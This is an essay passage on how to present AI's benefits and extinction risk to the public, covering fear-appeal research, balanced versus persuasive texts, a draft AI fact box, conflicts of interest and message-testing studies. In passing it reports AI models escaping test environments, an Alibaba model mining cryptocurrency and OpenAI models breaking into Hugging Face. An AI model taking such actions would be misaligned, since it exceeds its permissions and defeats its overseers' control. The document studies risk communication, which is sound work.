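One solution is to ask several groups the same question. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The definition is clear, but readers could confuse its 10%, the share of people who die, with the 10% in Hubinger's estimate, which is the chance that everyone dies.

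A writer can work through a low, a middle and a high estimate to show whether the disagreement would change the decision. Someone who accepted the 0.6% threshold from the cancer example would accept the gamble if the added risk was 0.1%, but reject it at 1% or 16%. Admitting uncertainty is unlikely to alarm people. In the review by Ancker and colleagues, giving a range often made no difference to how large a danger seemed, though it sometimes made the danger seem larger than a single number did. Explaining the uncertainty in words had no detectable effect.

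### Stories and statistics

A writer could leave out most of the numbers and tell a story instead. The best-known evidence for this comes from an experiment in *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007). Adding statistics about hunger to a story about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl, cut the average donation by about 40%.

In another of their experiments, with 121 people, half the participants first read that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. This lowered gifts for Rokia from $2.83 to $1.36 but hardly changed gifts from those who saw only statistics ($1.17 to $1.26). The researchers concluded that learning about the bias seemed to make people more callous.

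Someone explaining AI has no good reason to leave out the numbers, although the lesson for charities seemed to be to keep statistics away from stories. Applied to AI, that lesson would mean describing one patient waiting for a cancer drug without mentioning the ten million people who die of cancer each year. The lesson assumes that stories have an advantage that statistics weaken, but the later replication found no advantage. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists no other attempt to replicate the result. A fundraiser might still test a story on its own. But explaining AI is meant to help readers understand, and a reader who gives less after seeing the whole problem may have understood it better.

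There is more support for the claim that stories change how likely an event seems. In three of four findings reviewed by Ancker and colleagues, anecdotes about people who had suffered a harmful event, such as a side effect, made that event seem more probable. A vivid story has inflated readers' estimate of a rare event if they raise it without having learned anything about how often such events happen. The story of the Alibaba model that mined cryptocurrency could make rogue AI seem more likely in this way, and an account of one remarkable recovery could do the same for cures. A writer who tells either story should say how common such cases are, or that nobody knows.

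Some outcomes are also easier to tell stories about than others. Cancer patients can describe what a cure would mean to them, but any story about human extinction has to be fiction. An article that illustrates the benefit with a real patient and gives only a percentage for the danger may make the benefit more vivid, whatever the numbers are. A story can still help explain how something would happen, such as how a drug reaches patients or how a company could lose control of a model, while figures for both the benefit and the risk show how large each one is.

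### Fear and the ability to act

A warning about extinction may frighten readers who can do very little about it. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which describes how people respond to frightening messages. In this model, people first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems serious, they consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

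People who are confident about both try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated, while people who are not confident try to control their fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoidance, playing down the threat and rejecting the message among the ways they do this. The model therefore predicts that many people who read Hubinger's estimate will avoid thinking about it, because they have no step like vaccination to protect themselves from superintelligence.

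Research on fear appeals, messages that use a threat to persuade people to act, is more encouraging. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards what the message recommended by 0.29 standard deviations, so about 61% of the people who saw one would score above the average for those who didn't.

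The effect was 0.43 when the message told people that they could act or that acting would work, and 0.21 when it did not. Messages without such a statement did not backfire, although the strictest reading of the theory predicts that they would. Depicting high rather than moderate fear made no detectable difference, though only 21 samples tested this and the margin of error was wide. This result does not support making a warning about extinction as frightening as possible.

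These findings may not carry over well to AI. Most of the studies concerned health, where people can often protect themselves. Only 13 samples dealt with the environment or society, and the range of uncertainty around their average effect of 0.24 extended almost to zero. Researchers also still dispute whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think they provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Only one of the 54 articles covered in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* measured behaviour, and in that study the fear appeal did not increase uptake of a tetanus vaccine.

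Tannenbaum and colleagues also counted a message as effective if it moved people towards its recommendation, whether or not it helped them judge the danger more accurately. By that measure, a warning that made readers greatly overestimate the risk of extinction could count as a success. Someone who wants readers to weigh AI's benefits and risks needs their concern to match the evidence, and research on persuasion doesn't show how to bring that about.

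A writer can still tell readers what might reduce the danger. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Learning that many experts see something worth doing may increase readers' sense of response efficacy. It does little for self-efficacy, because one person cannot slow an industry. A writer can truthfully say that governments and companies can act, and that an individual can add a little pressure by voting, writing to a legislator or choosing where to work.

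Very large numbers may make a small contribution feel pointless. Small and colleagues suspected that statistics lowered gifts for Rokia partly by reminding donors of all the children they could not help, though the failed replication leaves little evidence that gifts fall in this way. If they are right, telling readers about 820 million expected deaths could discourage them from acting. A writer could instead describe what an action might achieve rather than what it would leave undone. For instance, lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would avert 82 million expected deaths. But nobody has measured how much any campaign would lower the risk, so claiming that a particular petition would save that many lives would be falsely precise.

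## Presenting benefits and risks together

A writer who has comparable figures for AI's benefits and dangers still has to decide how to present them. Someone arguing for a pause in AI development could write a one-sided message, which covers only the danger, or a two-sided message, which also admits that a pause would delay cures. Persuasion researchers call a two-sided message refutational if it answers the opposing points, perhaps by arguing that the delay would be short, and nonrefutational if it doesn't.

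### Answering the other side

*Testing a model of message sidedness* (Allen, Hale and colleagues, 1990) compared all three approaches using 17 different messages. Refutational messages were the most persuasive, followed by one-sided messages and then nonrefutational ones. Mike Allen found the same order in 1991, when he combined the results of earlier experiments.

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, published another meta-analysis in 1999, whose main results appear in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Refutational messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies. Nonrefutational messages were less persuasive, with an average correlation of −0.05 across 65 studies. Both effects are small. If half the readers of a one-sided message end up above some level of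 agreement, about 56% of the readers of a refutational message would too, compared with about 46% of the readers of a nonrefutational one.

A persuader can't count on even these small differences. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed the 107 studies, which had 20,111 participants. With both kinds of two-sided message combined, the average correlation was −0.002, probably because the gain from answering objections and the loss from leaving them unanswered cancelled out. They also estimated that the result of a new study would fall between −0.28 and +0.27, so in any particular case a two-sided message could do clearly better or clearly worse than a one-sided one.

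O'Keefe's 1999 review found that in advertising, where readers expect a sales pitch, admitting a weakness without answering it made the advertisement more believable but no more persuasive.

Like the research on fear appeals, these experiments measure a message's success by whether it moves people towards the writer's position. But readers who learn a good reason on the other side should become a little less convinced, so the small loss of persuasiveness in nonrefutational messages may be a sign that they informed readers.

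Answering an objection can also mislead. The reply "Cures are no use to an extinct species" ignores the chance that people survive to use them, so it sounds more decisive than it is. Writers can check whether someone who holds the opposing view would accept their statement of it. They should correct factual errors, but when people disagree because their values or forecasts differ, it is usually more honest to present both points without trying to settle the disagreement.

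### Balanced and persuasive texts compared

In 2020 Michael Blastland and four colleagues proposed five rules for communicating evidence in the journal *Nature*. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, summarise them as follows:

- Aim to inform people's choices, not to push them towards an option.
- Describe both benefits and costs or risks, but make clear where the weight of evidence lies.
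- Disclose uncertainties.
- State the quality of the evidence.
- Correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

Many communicators fear that admitting drawbacks and doubts will make people trust them less. Kerr and colleagues tested this in two experiments. Each compared an official persuasive text with a version the researchers rewrote to follow all five rules. Three of the five researchers had helped write the rules, so they had a stake in the outcome, but they registered their plans in advance.

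The first experiment took place in April 2021 with UK adults under 50 who had not yet received a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read a text adapted from the National Health Service website, which encouraged vaccination and called the vaccines "safe and effective". Another read a balanced text that presented vaccination as a personal choice. It gave the number of infections with and without the vaccine in a typical clinical trial, and how often side effects occurred. It also said that nobody knew how long protection would last, and that the vaccines don't alter DNA or affect fertility.

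In the second experiment, UK adults read about a proposed nuclear power plant. The persuasive text came from government documents and covered low-carbon electricity, 10,000 jobs and a plan to cut construction costs. The balanced text kept those benefits and added that nuclear energy costs more than renewables, that safe operation and waste storage are difficult, and that the jobs estimate was of low quality. The two nuclear texts were about equally long, whereas the balanced vaccine text was almost twice as long as the persuasive one.

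Participants rated how far they trusted the information and the unnamed people who had produced it, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | COVID-19 vaccines | Nuclear power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,959 | 1,034 |
| Trust in the information: persuasive text | 5.28 | 4.70 |
| Trust in the information: balanced text | 5.39 | 4.92 |
| Trust in its producers: persuasive text | 5.16 | 4.35 |
| Trust in its producers: balanced text | 5.28 | 4.63 |

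Chance could easily explain the differences for vaccines but not those for nuclear power. The researchers asked participants for their opinions before they read anything, and most of the benefit came from those who already had doubts. The published coefficients imply that someone one standard deviation more sceptical of vaccines than average would trust the balanced information about a quarter of a point more than the persuasive information. The difference would be about 0.6 points for an equally sceptical reader of the nuclear texts. Sceptics in both experiments also argued back less in their heads when reading the balanced text than when reading the persuasive one, and vaccine sceptics felt less angry.

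The balanced vaccine text earned more trust than the persuasive one from everyone whose prior opinion of the vaccines was below about 5.1 on a scale of 1 to 7, including people mildly in favour. Only the most enthusiastic 14% trusted the persuasive text slightly more, and they trusted both texts a great deal.

Readers of the persuasive text supported the power plant more than readers of the balanced text did, although they trusted their text less. Every group read a text, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the persuasive text had raised support or the balanced one had lowered it. Vaccination intentions were about the same in both groups.

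These results are encouraging for explanations of AI, and nuclear power is a fairly close comparison. But both persuasive texts favoured a technology, so the experiments are a better guide to people who doubt AI's benefits than to people who doubt its dangers. They can't show whether someone who finds extinction by AI absurd would trust a balanced warning more than an alarming one. Kerr and colleagues also applied all five rules at once, so the experiments can't show which rules increased trust.

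### What drug fact boxes achieved

The physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed the drug facts box, a one-page table of a medicine's benefits and harms that resembles the nutrition label on food. Wiencke's *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"* describes a trial they published with a colleague in 2009, in which 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs with either a facts box for each drug or the usual list of risks and side effects. Of those who saw the boxes, 70% recognised that one drug was much more effective, compared with 8% of the others. Woloshin told WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* that 68% of people chose the better drug with the boxes, compared with about 30% without them.

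The second trial had 219 participants and concerned drugs that prevent heart disease, according to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*. Of the people shown the box, 72% correctly identified how much one of the drugs reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those who weren't. Almost two-thirds of the people without the box overestimated the drug's benefit at least tenfold.

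These differences are so large mainly because the usual advertisements didn't state how well the drugs worked. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, isolated the effect of the table by giving 2,305 UK adults the same facts either in a table or in prose. The facts were about antibiotics for ear infections or flu vaccination for older adults. People who saw a table answered 80% of the questions correctly, and those who read prose answered 70% correctly. When they answered from memory about six weeks later, the two groups got 30% and 28% right. The table did not change how much people trusted the information or which treatment they would recommend.

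*Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* describes an earlier guideline on health information that made no clear recommendation on fact boxes because it could include only two small trials of them. Taken together, the trials suggest that someone explaining AI should first include the essential facts about both benefits and risks. Presenting those facts in a table also helps, but less.

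Participants' comments in the trial by Brick and colleagues point to two mistakes to avoid. The researchers had accidentally left out the source of the figures, and some participants said they couldn't judge the information without it. Others thought "out of 100" meant that only 100 people had taken part in the medical research. About 8% of those who commented mentioned sample size.

### A draft fact box for AI

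This draft applies the same format to one large benefit of AI and one large risk.

| If companies build much more capable AI | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen | AI helps to cure most cancers years earlier than medicine would otherwise manage | People lose control of an AI system and it kills everyone |
| To whom | Cancer patients who can get treatment; about 10 million people now die of cancer each year | All 8.2 billion people, and everyone who would have been born later |
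| How likely, and according to whom | No agreed estimate. In a 2023 survey, 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones | No agreed estimate. In the same survey, researchers' median answer for extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power was 5%, and the mean was 16%. One safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic puts extinction within ten years above 10% |
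| Evidence so far | AI can predict protein shapes that once took months or years to work out, but has not cured a common cancer | AI models have escaped from test environments, but none has caused a disaster on this scale |
| What experts dispute | Whether faster discoveries would mean faster cures, since testing and making drugs takes years | Whether AI this powerful is close, whether it would escape control, and whether anyone can estimate the odds |
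| What would raise the odds | Quicker clinical trials | A race that leaves little time for safety research |
| What would lower the odds | Discoveries that work in the laboratory but fail in patients | Reliable ways to control AI, or slower development |
| Without such AI | Medicine keeps improving, probably more slowly | This risk disappears, but pandemics and nuclear war remain |

The box pairs extinction with a cure for most cancers because both are very large and neither has happened. Pairing either one with a minor effect on the other side, such as help with email or an occasional wrong answer, would make that side look trivial. A longer version could add a second pair for everyday effects, such as time saved and jobs lost. Another writer might choose a larger benefit, such as centuries of healthy life.

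The two cells on likelihood don't match as well as they should, because 68% is the share of researchers who expect more good than bad, not the chance of a cure. A single percentage in each cell would be tidier, but it would mean inventing one for the cure. The box names the people behind each figure, and one person's employer, so that readers can judge what those people know and what they might gain. The box doesn't use "out of 100" because some readers would look for the 100 cases.

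The last row is modeled on the drug facts box, which compares people who took a drug with people who didn't. Without such a comparison, readers might credit AI with every future medical advance, or assume that humanity would be safe if nobody built it.

The order in which benefits and risks appear can affect how readers weigh them. In 1994 Curtis Haugtvedt and Duane Wegener gave people two opposing messages on the same topic. The first message had more influence on people with a personal stake in the topic, and the second had more influence on everyone else. Order could therefore matter a good deal in an article that spends ten paragraphs on cures and then ten on extinction. The table should reduce the problem, because readers see a benefit and a risk together in every row. A publisher could also swap the columns in half the copies.

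### Equal space and unequal evidence

False balance means treating two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. News coverage of climate change is the standard example. In 2004 Maxwell and Jules Boykoff reported that about half of the articles they sampled from leading US newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, long after most climate scientists had concluded that humans were causing it.

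Telling readers how many experts hold each view may not stop a pair of opposing comments from distorting their sense of how much the experts agree. In a 2016 experiment by Derek Koehler, participants saw how many economists had agreed or disagreed with various claims. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side, and they distinguished less clearly between claims that nearly all the economists accepted and claims that divided them.

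Covering AI by interviewing one person who expects extinction and another who calls the idea nonsense creates a slightly different distortion, because it leaves out most researchers, who hold neither view. In the 2023 survey, nearly half of the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones, such as human extinction. A typical view in the field is therefore closer to "probably good, with a real chance of disaster" than to either guest's opinion.

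Giving benefits and risks equal space can also mislead if one side is specific and the other vague. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025) says that people who warn about AI give "lip service" to benefits that are "almost invariably ill-defined", such as "curing disease". The essay comes from a think tank that favours rapid innovation, and its claim that no general-purpose technology ever met such an obsession with risk is hard to check. But the criticism of vagueness is fair, and it also applies to the Yahoo/YouGov question about cures. The risks can be the vague side too, as when a company describes a product's advantages in detail and then mentions "potential risks".

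In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rudolf and Florence suggest several reasons why hopes for AI have become less vivid in AI safety circles. People who expect extinction focus on avoiding it, and those who work on policy avoid futuristic ideas so as not to seem odd. Rudolf and Florence try to be more concrete by describing AI that files taxes and returns parcels, software agents that search every job advertisement on someone's behalf, and negotiating systems that help countries find a compromise before they go to war.

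Readers can check and correct a concrete claim about AI's benefits, but not a vague one such as that AI will "transform education". For example, Rudolf and Florence argue that AI tutoring could be a big deal because one-to-one teaching by humans raises results by two standard deviations. That figure dates from 1984, and a large review in 2020 found an average effect of about 0.37 standard deviations.

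A table can give benefits and harms matching rows and still show that the evidence favours one side. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces one such table, a facts box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The benefit cells show no meaningful improvement over a placebo in memory, reasoning or daily functioning, while the harm cells give figures for brain swelling and bleeding.

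Some critics reject the two-sided approach to AI. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) describe people who recognise the technology's harms but leave room for responsible use as occupying an "untenable middle ground". They argue that a real need, such as access to health advice, does not prove that a chatbot meets it or is worth its harms. This is a good reason to demand evidence for claimed benefits, but not to omit them, because readers who never see the claims can't judge whether the evidence for them is weak.

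### When the people who warn also sell the product

Kerr and colleagues did not tell participants who had written the texts, but readers of a warning about AI usually know that it came from someone at an AI company. Researchers often divide credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, where trustworthiness means a willingness to communicate accurately. AI companies know a lot about how their models work, but their trustworthiness is harder to judge because they profit from the technology.

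Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post that the danger was "not a marketing stunt". Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, replied that a warning can be sincere and still work as promotion. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that OpenAI and Anthropic, both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, need investors to believe they are building the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that could end civilisation fits that description. He adds that researchers and executives issued similar warnings in March 2023, before investors put in hundreds of billions of dollars more.

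His argument is more convincing about investors than about customers. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and reports themes including efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. So companies seem to advertise convenience when they pay to reach the public. Research on the affect heuristic also suggests that warnings would make poor advertisements, because people who read that a technology is dangerous tend to think it less useful.

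A reader can handle a doubtful source by asking how likely the warning would be if the danger were not serious. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that the danger is serious. They think an AI company would issue a warning in 80% of cases where it was serious, and in 60% of cases where it wasn't, because the warning also attracts investors. By Bayes' rule, hearing the warning should raise their belief only to about 13%:

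(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.13

An employee who resigns in protest has less to gain. If employees would resign in 5% of cases where the danger was serious and 1% of cases where it wasn't, the same reader's belief should rise to about 36%. Giving up a salary shows that a person is sincere, but they may still be wrong. If employees resigned in 4% rather than 1% of the cases where the danger wasn't serious, the reader's belief should rise only to about 12%. All these percentages are invented, but they show why a warning from a company with something to sell should count as weak evidence that the danger is serious.

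The same reasoning applies to a company's promises about cures. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* points out that experts may have conflicts of interest and frequently disagree, and that people can be misled if they rely on expert advice without knowing its basis. A useful article therefore gives the reasons behind an estimate as well as the name and employer of the person who made it.

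Where an article discloses a source's affiliation may matter. Psychologists have described a sleeper effect, in which people at first discount a message from an unreliable source but are more persuaded later, as they forget the source faster than the message. The effect seems more likely when people learn about the source only after reading the message. Writing "an Anthropic researcher estimates" before the number is therefore safer than explaining the connection at the end of the article.

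### Four attempts to cover both sides

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written at length about both AI's benefits and its risks, but in separate essays. *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, describes what could happen if everything goes well. It predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, with results such as eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan. The Foundation for American Innovation called it one of the most concrete accounts of what success would mean. *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, covers the risks, including AI systems that act against human interests, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, governments or companies that use it to seize power, and mass unemployment.

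Each of Amodei's two essays is more specific than most writing on its subject, but each gives a one-sided picture, so readers have to weigh the benefits against the risks themselves. The benefits essay mostly sets aside the chance of disaster, so the cures it describes depend on humanity surviving. Combining the essays would require estimating how likely things are to go well and how the pace of development affects both the cures and the dangers. Amodei also has perhaps the most to gain of any source if readers conclude that AI is extraordinary and safest in his company's hands.

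The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) presents both AI's benefits and its risks. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. He interviews people who expect catastrophe, people who expect abundance, and the heads of AI companies. The personal story gives viewers a reason to care about both outcomes. But a film presents its speakers one after another, and viewers may judge them by how warm or frightening they seem. Tristan Harris, who appears in the film, has remarked that viewers tended to keep their earlier leaning, but this is his impression rather than a measured result.

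*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts people's views by how seriously they take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take bottlenecks, the human and organisational obstacles that slow its effects. People who take the potential seriously but not the bottlenecks believe that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a view the three researchers attribute to many AI chief executives. The researchers take both seriously. They call AI transformative but expect institutions to determine how quickly it changes society, and they want society to prepare for failures instead of relying mainly on alignment.

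*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects both utopian and dystopian visions of AI as something like a separate species. The essay also counts electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

The chart is useful because it separates two beliefs that a single scale from optimist to pessimist would mix together. The essay is less fair to Amodei. It links to his prediction of compressed progress as an example of ignoring bottlenecks, but *Machines of Loving Grace* discusses several, including slow experiments, missing data and clinical trials. They are part of the reason he predicts progress over years rather than overnight. Kapoor and colleagues also say little about the gains, which they describe as "broad societal benefits", the kind of phrase the Foundation for American Innovation objected to.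 Their essay also announces a new research organisation devoted to bottlenecks, so they have a stake in the argument.

Bottlenecks may delay AI's benefits more than its worst harms. A new drug needs trials, approval, factories and doctors, while someone who used AI to design a virus would need a laboratory but no regulator's permission. But a company whose customers don't trust its AI agents may also be slow to give those agents dangerous amounts of power. Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on resilience makes sense in either case, because better hospitals and stronger computer security would limit the damage from many kinds of failure.

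### Deliberative polls and citizens' panels

People can spend days in organised deliberation, compared with a few minutes or hours on an article or film. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers first survey a random sample of the public. Participants then receive briefing material that advisers with opposing views have checked. They discuss it in small groups with trained moderators, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again.

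Meta used this method with Stanford University in October 2023. More than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. In each country, most participants thought that AI had had a positive impact, and most accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. Meta was building chatbots at the time, so it was even more important than usual that the briefing material be balanced. The event focused on chatbot design, so it is weak evidence of how people would weigh possible cures from AI against the risk of extinction.

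Citizens' juries are smaller and usually end in recommendations. In 2019, two UK juries with 36 members in total considered AI systems that were accurate but couldn't explain their decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors to patients, but valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. Their answers depended on how harmful a mistake would be and who would suffer from it, so they came closer to weighing benefits and risks than a general verdict on AI would. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens over three weekends to advise on AI in the European Union. A panel's recommendations, however, don't show how each member's estimates of benefit and risk changed.

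Changes of opinion were clearer in a South Korean deliberation on nuclear power. In 2017 the government asked 471 citizens whether to finish two partly built reactors. They studied material that both supporters and opponents had contributed to, then met for three days. Support for finishing the reactors rose from about 37% to almost 60%, as many undecided people made up their minds. Yet 53% wanted the country to reduce its reliance on nuclear power. Participants could express both views because the organisers had asked about the reactors and the long-term policy separately. Organisers of a deliberation on AI could similarly ask separate questions about whether to allow current medical uses, whether to build more powerful systems, and how quickly to build them.

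Longer discussion may still leave people far apart on the size of the danger. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who spent eight weeks reading and debating each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. This group's disagreement therefore did not come mainly from unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments. Members of the public might move further, since the participants were experts and experienced forecasters, many with settled opinions.

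## Testing whether a message worked

The organisers of a deliberation can see whether people changed their minds because they ask the same questions before and after. A writer usually has only page views and comments, which show that an explanation of AI reached people but not how it affected their views. To test an explanation, the writer first has to decide what it was meant to do, such as help readers judge AI on better grounds, make them worry more, persuade them to support a policy, or get them to act, for example by signing a petition.

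### Judgement, concern, support and action

A message can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans used dials to record their reactions to arguments about AI risk. In the first round, people supported six proposed policies, such as a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for those policies might gain little by making people more afraid. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about catastrophic AI risk increased people's estimates of the risk the most, but a more hopeful one produced the most support for regulation.

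A message's effect on opinion can also differ from its effect on action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had chatbots talk to 14,779 UK adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of their two experiments, a conversation raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight strategies the researchers compared, telling chatbots to supply facts was among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it.

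The effects on opinion and on signing had a correlation of 0.18 across the eight strategies and 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment. With so few strategies and versions to compare, neither figure rules out a moderate link, but a campaigner can't assume that the message that changes the most opinions will also collect the most signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition and produced signatures mainly among people who already had, which may be one reason the correlations were low.

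Researchers can avoid confusing these aims by measuring each one. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) did so in an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They recorded what people knew, what they expected AI to do to the economy, which policies they wanted and whether they signed petitions.

Better judgement is the hardest aim to test, because nobody knows the true chance of extinction or of a cure. A reader whose estimate of extinction rises from 1% to 60% may have learned something or overreacted. But researchers can check for signs of good judgement. Readers should be able to answer factual questions about the text. Their estimates should change only where the text gives evidence, so an article on cancer research that doesn't mention safety should leave their estimate of extinction roughly unchanged. They should also respond more strongly to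 a benefit or danger when it is ten times larger.

### The Seismic message test

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of messages about AI risk, a survey by the Seismic Foundation and its partners. They wanted to find out what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 US respondents 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

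The study used best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four.

Two choices reveal a lot. If someone picks A as best and D as worst from A, B, C and D, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. A simple way to score a message is:

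(times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) ÷ times shown

In this test, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A message that people chose as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times would score 0.2. The method also stops people from giving every message the same high rating, as they can on an ordinary scale.

Among the themes, jobs came first, children also scored high, and weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk had the lowest average and ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

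Trippenbach and colleagues had expected this. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast AI could improve, and struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI, and large replications have given little support to the theory behind their claim about reminders of death. Their argument about personal experience is more plausible. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and a parent can easily imagine a child becoming too attached to a chatbot.

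They also point to Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023, then rose in August 2025 after news reports linked a chatbot to the suicide of a 16-year-old. The team hopes that laws prompted by such harms will also reduce larger dangers, since safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability could apply to any advanced model. It acknowledges that politicians might only set age limits for chatbots.

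### What a ranking leaves out

Best-worst scores are relative. Each answer adds one "best" and one "worst", so the scores balance out around zero however strong or weak the messages are. Jobs could therefore come first even if no message moved anyone, and extinction could come last even if its messages moved many people, as long as the others moved more.

Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could write on a theme. One mental-health message, written as a personal story about an AI therapist, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero.

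Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than acting on it. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

A British trial that did offer people a real petition produced a different order. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. Extinction again came last, but jobs scored well below environmental harms, which the American test had not included. More than a quarter of participants signed a petition for AI regulation.

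The post also compares a London protest about extinction, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which drew more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is poor evidence about the two subjects, since marching takes far more effort than signing.

Both research teams want to mobilise the public. Social Change Lab promises evidence that campaigners can use immediately in its Manifund funding request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be", although such stories can make a rare harm seem common. None of the 18 American messages stated a benefit either, so the test can't show which would help people weigh benefits against risks.

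The ranking may also be out of date. The survey took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation, and the Engagious focus groups suggest that events can make extinction easier to take seriously. In the first round, Engagious supported concern about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and these persuaded liberals more than conservatives. In the second round, in August 2026, it instead described how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Participants now found catastrophe plausible, and many were horrified.

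However, Engagious did not assign people to the two versions at random, and it also changed other parts of the script. For example, the second version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics less resistant.

Engagious tested a script about AI's benefits, but presented it as the opposing side's case. Participants disbelieved many of its claims about longer lives, food production and the economy. This finding is useful to a campaign preparing for a debate, but it is weaker evidence of whether people would believe a careful account of the benefits, with figures and sources.

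### An evening at Harvard

A stronger test is to ask the same people for their views before and after they hear the message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports such a test, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, followed by 13 minutes of audience questions.

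Attendees chose one of seven bands for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The change in the median makes the shift look larger than it was. A median depends only on the middle answer, so it can jump a whole band when a few people near the middle change theirs. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The table shows how this varied with what people said they had already heard or read about the subject. It omits one person who had heard nothing.

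| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Did not change | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
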